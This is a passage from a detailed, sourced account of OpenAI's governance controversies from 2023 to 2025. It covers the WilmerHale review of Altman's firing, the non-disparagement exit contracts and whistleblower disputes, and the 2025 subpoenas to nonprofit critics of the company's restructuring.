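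OpenAI summarized the findings in a few paragraphs, which were more favorable to the former directors than the talk of a coup had been. The lawyers concluded that the board's November statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, not to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters on a call that the directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The lawyers also found that the directors had hurried, had not told the people who most needed advance notice, and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

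OpenAI reported little about Altman himself beyond a "breakdown in trust" and the finding that "his conduct did not mandate removal". Conduct that mandates removal leaves a board no choice, but WilmerHale found that the directors had a choice and that firing Altman was one of their options. That settles a question about the board's powers but doesn't establish whether he had lied to them. The finding about the November statement doesn't establish this either, because it confirms only that the directors gave their real reasons, and those reasons could still have been unsound.

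People have drawn opposite conclusions from this gap. One reader of an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned that lying to a board would surely mandate removal, so the lawyers must have found no evidence of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that OpenAI would have said so if the directors had imagined the problem, so Altman's actions must have played some part. Both infer too much, because boards sometimes keep executives who have misled them, and lawyers can report that trust broke down without deciding whose fault it was. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish a finding that Altman had been honest, so its failure to publish one counts slightly against him.

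The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) left the clearance unqualified, but the more exact opening sentence limited it to wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

### The missing report

Farrow and his co-author, Andrew Marantz, established in 2026 that WilmerHale had delivered these findings only in oral briefings, with no written report. Bloomberg Law had attributed the findings to "a report", and OODA Loop had written that the lawyers had just submitted one, which OpenAI was not publishing. Outsiders received OpenAI's own announcement, which Farrow put at 800 words. When Taylor and Summers later quoted what "WilmerHale found", the words they quoted came from OpenAI's summary.

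Farrow contrasted this with the inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, whose published reports ran to hundreds of pages. Accounting fraud had destroyed both companies, and a boardroom quarrel at a private company would not normally lead to a report of that length.

As the review was starting, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) reported arguments for and against keeping its findings secret. Jason de Bretteville, who advises company boards, said boards like to hire law firms for such work because attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, protects what the firm discovers. He thought it generally unwise to publicize the findings. But Bloomberg Law suggested that OpenAI might have more reason than most companies to be open, since regulators were examining its partnership with Microsoft. James Park, who teaches corporate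 governance at UCLA, thought secrecy could backfire and make the board look as if it had "something to hide". Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff, though he was guessing at its purpose before it had produced anything.

Privilege is a good reason not to publish a report but a weaker reason not to write one, because a company can show its own directors a privileged document. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had heard the lawyers' briefings, and Altman said he believed that everyone who later joined the board had. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an unnamed person with direct knowledge who called this "an absolute, outright lie." Farrow thought this person was right about the facts but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. OpenAI's 2024 summary mentioned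 briefings only for the committee, which is consistent with that person's account. Some board members told The New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review could make another one necessary.

Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake", which is hard to reconcile with its dozens of interviews, several of them with the people who had fired Altman. He also inferred from the magazine's account that the inquiry had covered only narrow questions of possible crimes, but OpenAI wrote that the lawyers had evaluated "management and governance issues". A written report would have shown which description was more accurate.

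### The exchange of May 2024

On Sunday 26 May 2024 Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist. They stood by Altman's dismissal and warned against trusting AI companies to govern themselves. They wrote that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They also complained that OpenAI had not made the WilmerHale report available to "employees, the press or the public". They apparently believed, as reporters did, that such a report existed.

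Toner gave more detail that week on the TED AI Show, a podcast. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints her account in full. She said Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave several examples and said there were others she could not share. Taylor sent the podcast a statement, which the host read at the end. On Thursday Taylor and Summers replied at greater length in The Economist, writing that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI.

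| The former directors' claim | The new board's reply | Does the reply address the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The board was not told about ChatGPT before its launch and learned of it on Twitter. | ChatGPT was a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months. | Partly. The reply makes the lapse look smaller without denying it. |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. | No specific reply. | No. |
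| Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. | WilmerHale found that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. | No. The claim is about what he told the directors. |
| Altman lied to other directors in order to push Toner off the board. | No specific reply. | No. |
| Two executives described "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots of Altman lying. | In six months the new directors had found him "highly forthcoming" and "consistently collegial" with managers. | Weakly. The reply concerns a later period. |
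| Employees were afraid to oppose Altman's return. | More than 95 percent of them asked for it. | No. Frightened employees might have signed too. |
| OpenAI had kept the WilmerHale report from staff and the public. | The review was extensive, and both women contributed to it. | No. |
| AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves. | OpenAI talks to governments about regulation, and Altman advises the US Department of Homeland Security. | Partly. Supporting regulation does not show that self-government works. |

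Taylor and Summers answered only one of Toner's examples in detail, the launch of ChatGPT, and it was among her weaker ones. They also argued that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Mowshowitz, who sided with Toner overall, agreed that not telling the board beforehand was "nowhere near as crazy as it now sounds", because the launch was quiet and expectations were low, but he still considered it a failure of process.

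Toner had offered the launch as one example of a pattern, and said that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for any single example. An accusation like that is hard to answer fairly, because an honest but disorganized executive would also have innocuous explanations. The Startup Fund, which invests in young companies under OpenAI's name, would have been a better test, because its ownership is a matter of record and an undisclosed stake bears directly on whether a director is independent.

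The reply's argument was mostly about safety. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". Marcus called this a straw man, because the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never said that an immediate danger forced it to act. He noted that the word "candour" appears nowhere in the reply. Some press coverage adopted the new board's version of the dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) said that the former directors had alleged that safety concerns "necessitated" the dismissal.

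Marcus is right about the substitution, but he separates candour from safety too sharply. Toner complained about safety processes, and said that Altman's inaccurate information made it impossible to know whether they worked. The New Yorker later reported that McCauley learned from an employee about a launch in India, where Microsoft had offered people an early ChatGPT although a mandatory safety review was incomplete. Altman had not mentioned this during many hours of briefing. A director could object to learning it from an employee instead of Altman even if she thought the product was harmless.

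The new directors' praise for Altman is honest but limited evidence. They worked with him just after he had lost and regained his job in a dispute about candour, when he had every reason to be forthcoming. The executives' complaints concerned earlier years. Toner said the two executives had since tried to "minimize" what they told the board. Transformer took this as a reference to Mira Murati. Murati's sworn testimony in 2026 that Altman was at times deceptive with her supports Toner on this point.

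On the podcast, Toner gave her explanation for Taylor's figure of 95 percent. She said staff had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once with a new board of his choosing. Some expected to make a lot of money from a coming share sale, and others loved their teams. She said people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were too scared to object. The claim about fear depends largely on Toner's word, but Taylor did not dispute it.

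Toner overstated one claim when she said that Altman "was actually fired" from Y Combinator. Paul Graham, its co-founder, answered that the firm had not wanted Altman to leave and had made him choose between two jobs. Mowshowitz thought this was the only contradiction of Toner's account so far, and he preferred the phrase "forced to choose". Toner should have used similar wording, since she was arguing that Altman was careless with the truth.

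### The anonymous attack on X

An anonymous poster on X called Toner a liar in a thread that drew around 200,000 views, and Marcus answered the main accusations. Neither Taylor nor Summers called her a liar.

The poster objected to Toner's account of ChatGPT, arguing that GPT-3.5, its underlying model, was already public. Marcus replied that programmers used GPT-3.5 as a component in their own software, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product. The poster had also never heard Altman say that he had no financial interest in OpenAI, and argued that Altman was entitled to a salary. Marcus pointed to Altman's sworn testimony to the US Senate: "I have no equity in OpenAI." That statement is narrower than the one Toner attributed to him, but it does show how he presented himself. Altman's salary is irrelevant to whether he told the board about the Startup Fund.

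The charge of "outright lying" came from comparing two of Toner's statements. On the podcast she said that many people "didn't want the company to fall apart, us included". In November 2023 she had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The statements are compatible, since a person can hope to avoid an outcome and still believe that duty might require it. Marcus added that the directors gave up their seats when the staff threatened to leave, which suggests that they wanted OpenAI to survive. His argument is sound but incomplete, because Toner was also willing that weekend to consider a merger with Anthropic, which many employees would not have regarded as survival.

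Marcus was less careful about motives. He called the poster one of Altman's "proxies", without offering evidence of a connection, and said the thread "was not in good faith". He wrote that he could not say whether Taylor and Summers had misdirected readers deliberately, but then accused them of protecting Altman at the expense of the board's mission. He also described the attacks on Toner, including theirs, as "verging on defamatory". The harshest thing Taylor and Summers wrote about her was that they regretted her returning to old issues "rather than moving forward".

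### Whether the review had settled the matter

In expressing that regret, Taylor and Summers also argued that Toner had no good reason to raise the issues again, because WilmerHale had "thoroughly examined" them. Such arguments can be sound, and courts have sensible reasons for refusing to hear the same case twice, but a court normally tells both sides what it decided.

For the argument to hold here, WilmerHale would have had to decide the disputed facts: whether Altman misrepresented McCauley's opinion of Toner to other directors, whether he told the board who owned the Startup Fund, and whether the information he gave it about safety reviews was accurate. The lawyers would also have needed to hear from employees who feared him, under a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI's summary mentions no such promise, and the company announced its anonymous hotline only when the review ended. OpenAI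 would then have had to publish the allegations, a finding on each, and enough reasoning for readers to follow. It could have left out names and legal advice, and might have needed only a few pages.

Taylor and Summers stressed that Toner and McCauley had given the review "ample input", but nobody outside the briefings knows whether WilmerHale's lawyers believed them.

The new directors had decent reasons for not reopening the dispute. They had taken over a company that had nearly lost its staff, and they had heard evidence that the public has not. Taylor said that the board's support for Altman was unanimous, so it included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him four months earlier. A board that has decided to keep its chief executive can hardly debate his honesty in a magazine, and Mowshowitz conceded that Taylor's statement was what a chairman in that position should say. The new board had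 also published findings that helped its predecessors, when it could have repeated the claim that they had staged a coup. But it was unreasonable for the board to expect others to stop asking about Altman's honesty while it kept the evidence private.

Toner and McCauley were also asking for trust. They published no screenshots or notes, and a reader of Mowshowitz's essay observed that they had given no public evidence of "outright lies". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the old board meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized", but he also thought that anyone who fires a chief executive should give the people affected a clear and convincing explanation. By May 2024, six months after the firing, the explanation was clearer but still lacked supporting documents, partly because directors have a duty of confidentiality. Former employees who might have backed them up had a different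 reason to keep quiet. Reporters revealed that month that OpenAI had been using exit contracts that forbade former employees to criticize the company.

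## 2024: exit contracts, dismissals and the answers given to former employees

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", but a few days later he added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Most people who had left the company said nothing. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox, Piper (2024) reported that they were silent because OpenAI's exit contract banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives.

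### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value, and for many of them it made up most of their expected pay. The equity vested in stages. Since 2019, OpenAI's paperwork had made even vested equity depend on what employees signed when they left, although employees assumed that equity was theirs once it had vested.

A departing OpenAI employee received a letter giving them 60 days to sign a "general release", in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The agreement also contained a non-disparagement clause, an indefinite promise not to criticize OpenAI, and a clause that prohibited the employee from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke a promise, could lose all their vested equity. Companies that want a former employee's silence normally offer extra money, which the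 employee can turn down, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned.

In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

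Another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers that instead threatened to exclude him from future "tender offers". Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI could therefore leave his equity worth very little by excluding him from every sale, and still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

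The secrecy clause did as much damage as the ban on criticism. People who read a cheerful farewell message could not know that its author might lose a fortune by writing a critical one, and most current employees did not know what they would have to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay published soon afterwards, put the number of former employees under the ban in the hundreds, and a company has less need to discredit critics when it can keep that many people silent by contract.

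### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024 "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He refused to sign the agreement required to keep his vested equity, and expected to lose it. TIME put the equity's value at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote online that it was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

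After refusing to sign the exit agreement, Kokotajlo was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. That duty covers information such as the design of an unreleased model, and most employers have good reason to impose one. A non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that are not secret. Kokotajlo could not publish OpenAI's technical plans, but he could say that he no longer trusted the company. He could also confirm that the exit agreement existed, because he had never promised to hide it.

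Helen Toner's paper on costly signals offers a way to read his decision. A person who gives up most of their savings to criticize an employer probably believes the criticism. His sacrifice is much weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI, because sincere people can be mistaken. If OpenAI kept the promise it made that May, he did not lose the equity, but he could not have known that when he refused.

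### What the executives knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Sam Altman wrote on X that the exit documents should never have contained such a provision and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

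Four days later Vox published some of the documents. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers repeated the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide at its absolute discretion who could join a tender offer.

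Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to know about the threat, but not that he read it, because chief executives sign long legal documents that their lawyers have prepared. Kwon's position is more awkward, since his letter was short and its purpose was to state the condition. Kwon also said that his team had found the problem before Vox wrote about it, but OpenAI told former staff only afterwards. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused".

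At least one former employee, Todor Markov, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and what part he played in them. Markov was among 12 former staff who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) quoted the accusation from his sworn declaration. He had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration added no new document. The papers that Vox published are better evidence, but they don't settle whether Altman lied.

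### The release of former staff

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, in a message that CNBC saw, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement clauses, whether or not they had signed the contract. It also removed the clauses from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

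OpenAI made an exception for "mutual" agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The exception makes some sense, because it would be unfair to release one side of an agreement and hold the other to it, but OpenAI could have offered to release both. Piper also wanted OpenAI to commit to never excluding critics from tender offers. The company said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change.

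A former employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had received the release but believed the secrecy clause still barred him from mentioning that he had ever been under the obligation. Human resources gave him permission to talk about it when he asked, but others may not have asked.

Even so, OpenAI answered this criticism better than most. It admitted the practice, apologized and changed the contract within a week, and its statements to reporters did not attack Kokotajlo or Piper. But the reporters had the documents by then, so a denial would have failed quickly.

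### Non-disparagement terms at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, which had presented itself as the more careful company, faced the same accusation in the summer of 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI risk, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that former staff could now say they had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and that Anthropic would not enforce these agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

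McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but that description was too kind to Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked there for six months in 2022, published the terms of his own agreement, which clearly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. After critics objected, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

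In other respects Nanda's contract was much milder than OpenAI's. He had no equity to lose, and he could have refused the cash payment he received. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The clause bound the company as well as him, and it exempted reports of crimes and disclosures that British employment law protects. Anthropic released him from it entirely when he asked. He then published a moderate criticism that the contract had kept private for two years. He wrote that he was "broadly a fan of Anthropic", but worried that it was speeding up the race to build more capable models.

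Terms like these are common in severance agreements. Employers say they want to avoid public arguments with people they have dismissed, where the employer often cannot respond without revealing personal details. This is a fair reason for an ordinary business to buy silence, but a weaker one for a company that asks the public to trust its account of a dangerous technology.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause, although in a dispute that was only partly about AI. In March 2025 it persuaded an emergency arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, to stop promoting a memoir about her years at the company. She had accepted the clause in her severance agreement. Meta called the book false, but her publisher pointed out that the order did not refer to the claims in it. Under the contract, Meta could restrict what she said without first proving that any of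 it was false.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, a month before Piper's article, OpenAI fired two researchers, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. The Information, a technology news site, reported the firings from one unnamed source and could not establish what the two were accused of leaking. It described Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, as an ally of Sutskever. People outside OpenAI therefore could not judge the accusation for weeks after it became public.

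Aschenbrenner gave his side in June, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His account began with a memo he wrote in 2023, arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. The senior managers who saw it mostly told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said the company's leaders were unhappy about this, and that human resources gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

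The following spring, he said, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved in it, whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done during the board crisis of November 2023. He had been one of the few employees not to sign the letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI then searched his files and found what it called the leak, a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He told Patel that colleagues did this all the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had itself announced a four-year plan for superalignment in 2023.

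He said OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders in ways the company disliked. But he said it also told him that it would have warned him instead of firing him if it had not already warned him over the security memo.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". The Times article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker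 read employees' discussions of new technology but did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI.

Bourgeois also disputed what Aschenbrenner had said about security. CryptoSlate quotes her as saying that OpenAI had addressed "this incident" and told its board about it before he joined the company. This was a factual answer and could be entirely correct, but it was probably about an earlier hack rather than the incident he described. The hack came months before Aschenbrenner joined in mid-2023, when the superalignment team was starting, while the incident he described happened after he had written his memo as an employee. A note on Patel's transcript warns that an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. The Times had connected his memo to the hack, which may explain the confusion.

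Much of the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal depends on documents that OpenAI holds. He admits that he sent the planning document outside the company, so OpenAI did not invent the leak. Whether it was serious depends on what the document contained and whether OpenAI punished others who shared drafts in the same way. A record of the dismissal meeting would show whether anyone mentioned the security memo. Without that record, the public has his recollection and a spokesperson's denial. As Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8*, the detailed version comes from one side.

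Some details suggest that his account is honest. He conceded that he had been undiplomatic and "probably annoying", and that OpenAI had every right to part with someone who disagreed with its direction. He also turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because getting it required signing an exit agreement. The equity had not yet vested, so the offer was closer to ordinary severance than the one Kokotajlo refused. But he gave his account while launching a long manifesto about the future of AI, and a dismissal for warning about Chinese spies suited its argument. Fortune (2025) reports that he later turned the manifesto into the investment case for a hedge fund, though the fund has no bearing on why he wrote a memo in 2023.

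OpenAI probably had a formal reason to discipline Aschenbrenner and was less inclined to be lenient because of the earlier warning. If so, Bourgeois's denial was misleading, since the memo would have decided the penalty even if it did not start the investigation. The warning is harder to defend than the firing, because the directors' job was to oversee the company, and an employee who tells them about a security weakness has not leaked anything. If Aschenbrenner described the warning correctly, OpenAI penalized him for giving the board information it needed.

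### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel released the interview, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team. The other two were Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, a former employee there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

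The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have few obligations to share what they know. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help enough, they wrote, because those cover illegal conduct and much of the risk from AI was not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

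1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, enforce none, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
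4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first request, at least for its own contracts, and its existing anonymous hotline partly met the second. The company replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The reply was polite but did not say whether OpenAI would accept the other commitments.

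The fourth request was the most contentious because it leaves the employee to judge when other channels have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI supported protection for whistleblowers in principle but called the letter a serious mistake. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they reserved the right to reveal what they heard. His concern is valid, since safety researchers depend on colleagues speaking openly. But the signatories proposed disclosure only as a last resort, and a company could make it rare by building channels employees trust. Aschenbrenner had used the most obvious existing channel, the board, and said he received a warning for it.

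### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and give up any right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. They also said the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting violations to the SEC. They asked the commission to investigate and to fine the company for each improper agreement.

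This was a more serious charge than Piper's, because the complaint described contracts that could keep evidence of lawbreaking from the government, while a promise not to criticize an employer in public mostly restricts what newspapers can print. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Both points were relevant, but neither establishes what the older contracts said. An employee deciding whether to call a regulator is likely to read the contract they signed, and may reasonably fear it more than they trust a separate policy. A company can easily avoid this problem, as Anthropic did with a one-sentence exception in its agreement with Nanda.

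### The argument over California's AI bill

The last exchange of the summer was about California's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, made them liable for some catastrophic harms, and protected employees who reported dangers. In August Kwon wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. He argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

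Kokotajlo and Saunders replied in an open letter that they were "disappointed but not surprised". They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely and honestly. They argued that California could not wait for Congress, and complained that Altman, who had repeatedly called for regulation, now opposed it when it was within reach. Kokotajlo also told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left in the previous several months.

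OpenAI's spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position". OpenAI was right on the narrow point that one can want federal rules and oppose a state's, and Kwon had given reasons that anyone could examine without trusting him. The former employees' charge of hypocrisy was itself an attack on Altman's sincerity, and it did not show that the bill was well designed. Their better argument was that preferring federal law does little for safety while Congress is not passing any, and OpenAI's complaint about mischaracterization did not answer it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

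## 2025: OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 much of the pressure on OpenAI came from outside foundations, campaign groups and small policy organizations that opposed its plan to change its legal structure. By October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven of them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suspected that they had ties to Elon Musk.

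The plan would have made OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the business, a shareholder in a new for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because the law restricts what a charity may do with its property. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes a letter in which California's deputy attorney general reminded OpenAI that its founding documents made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

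Musk, who owned the rival company xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its original mission. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company, and Sam Altman refused. OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign to bring it down while he built a competitor. A judge ruled in August that Musk had to face these claims, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Proof that he had paid outside groups to attack OpenAI would have helped the company's case, so it had a lawful reason to look for such payments.

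OpenAI also had some reason to think that Musk recruited allies. Court filings from August 2025 indicated that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance his takeover bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta agreed, according to Fortune (2026). But the filings concerned potential investors, not the charities OpenAI was now asking about.

### The groups that opposed the plan

Many people had their own reasons for objecting to the restructuring. Fortune reported that the open letter *Not For Private Gain* had the support of former OpenAI employees, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021. EyesOnOpenAI, a separate coalition of dozens of California foundations and nonprofits, asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

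The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It and the Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed from a little-known nonprofit into a large business. More than 10,000 people signed an open letter it organized asking OpenAI to explain the restructuring. Johnston told Field (2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*) that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

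Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, was more directly involved in the lawsuit. It was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief, which advised the court on a legal question and supported some of Musk's arguments. Encode had also worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, which the legislature was considering that summer.

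### How the subpoenas worked and what they demanded

Each side in an American civil lawsuit can gather evidence before the trial, a process called discovery, and can use subpoenas to demand documents from people and organizations outside the case. A lawyer in the case can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. The recipient can hand over the documents, object in writing, or ask the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena. If the recipient objects in writing, the side that wants the documents has to negotiate or ask a judge to order their release. Anyone who ignores a valid subpoena risks punishment for contempt of court.

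All of these options except ignoring the subpoena usually require a lawyer. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits would face heavy legal fees whether they answered the requests or tried to quash them. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

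OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests. Several were about Musk, including any part he had played in founding Encode and any money he had given it. In three requests that were not limited to Musk, OpenAI sought documents showing all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates; everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance; and everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said this last request covered his private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

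OpenAI also served separate subpoenas on Johnston and The Midas Project, demanding all their funding sources and all their documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston wrote that this amounted to demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public they had talked to about the restructuring. That is a fair description of what the documents would reveal, though the subpoenas did not use that wording. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have revealed those employees' identities to OpenAI.

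OpenAI reportedly subpoenaed another small group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), about its work on two other California bills. SB 1047 was the safety bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before, and the original version of AB 501 could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring.

### Whether Musk was behind the critics

OpenAI first raised the question of links to Musk with the sponsor of AB 501, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) made public a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wrote that CANI's positions echoed Musk's language and asked for a meeting and the names of its funders. CANI replied through a spokesperson that Musk did not fund it. It named two of its funders, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower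 who had died the year before.

Of the seven groups, CANI was the one OpenAI had the best grounds to suspect. It was new, had not yet filed public accounts, and had sponsored a bill aimed at one company's plans. Californians could reasonably want to know who was funding it. But Politico found no definite sign of a link to Musk apart from OpenAI's suggestions, and the evidence OpenAI later relied on was poor. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

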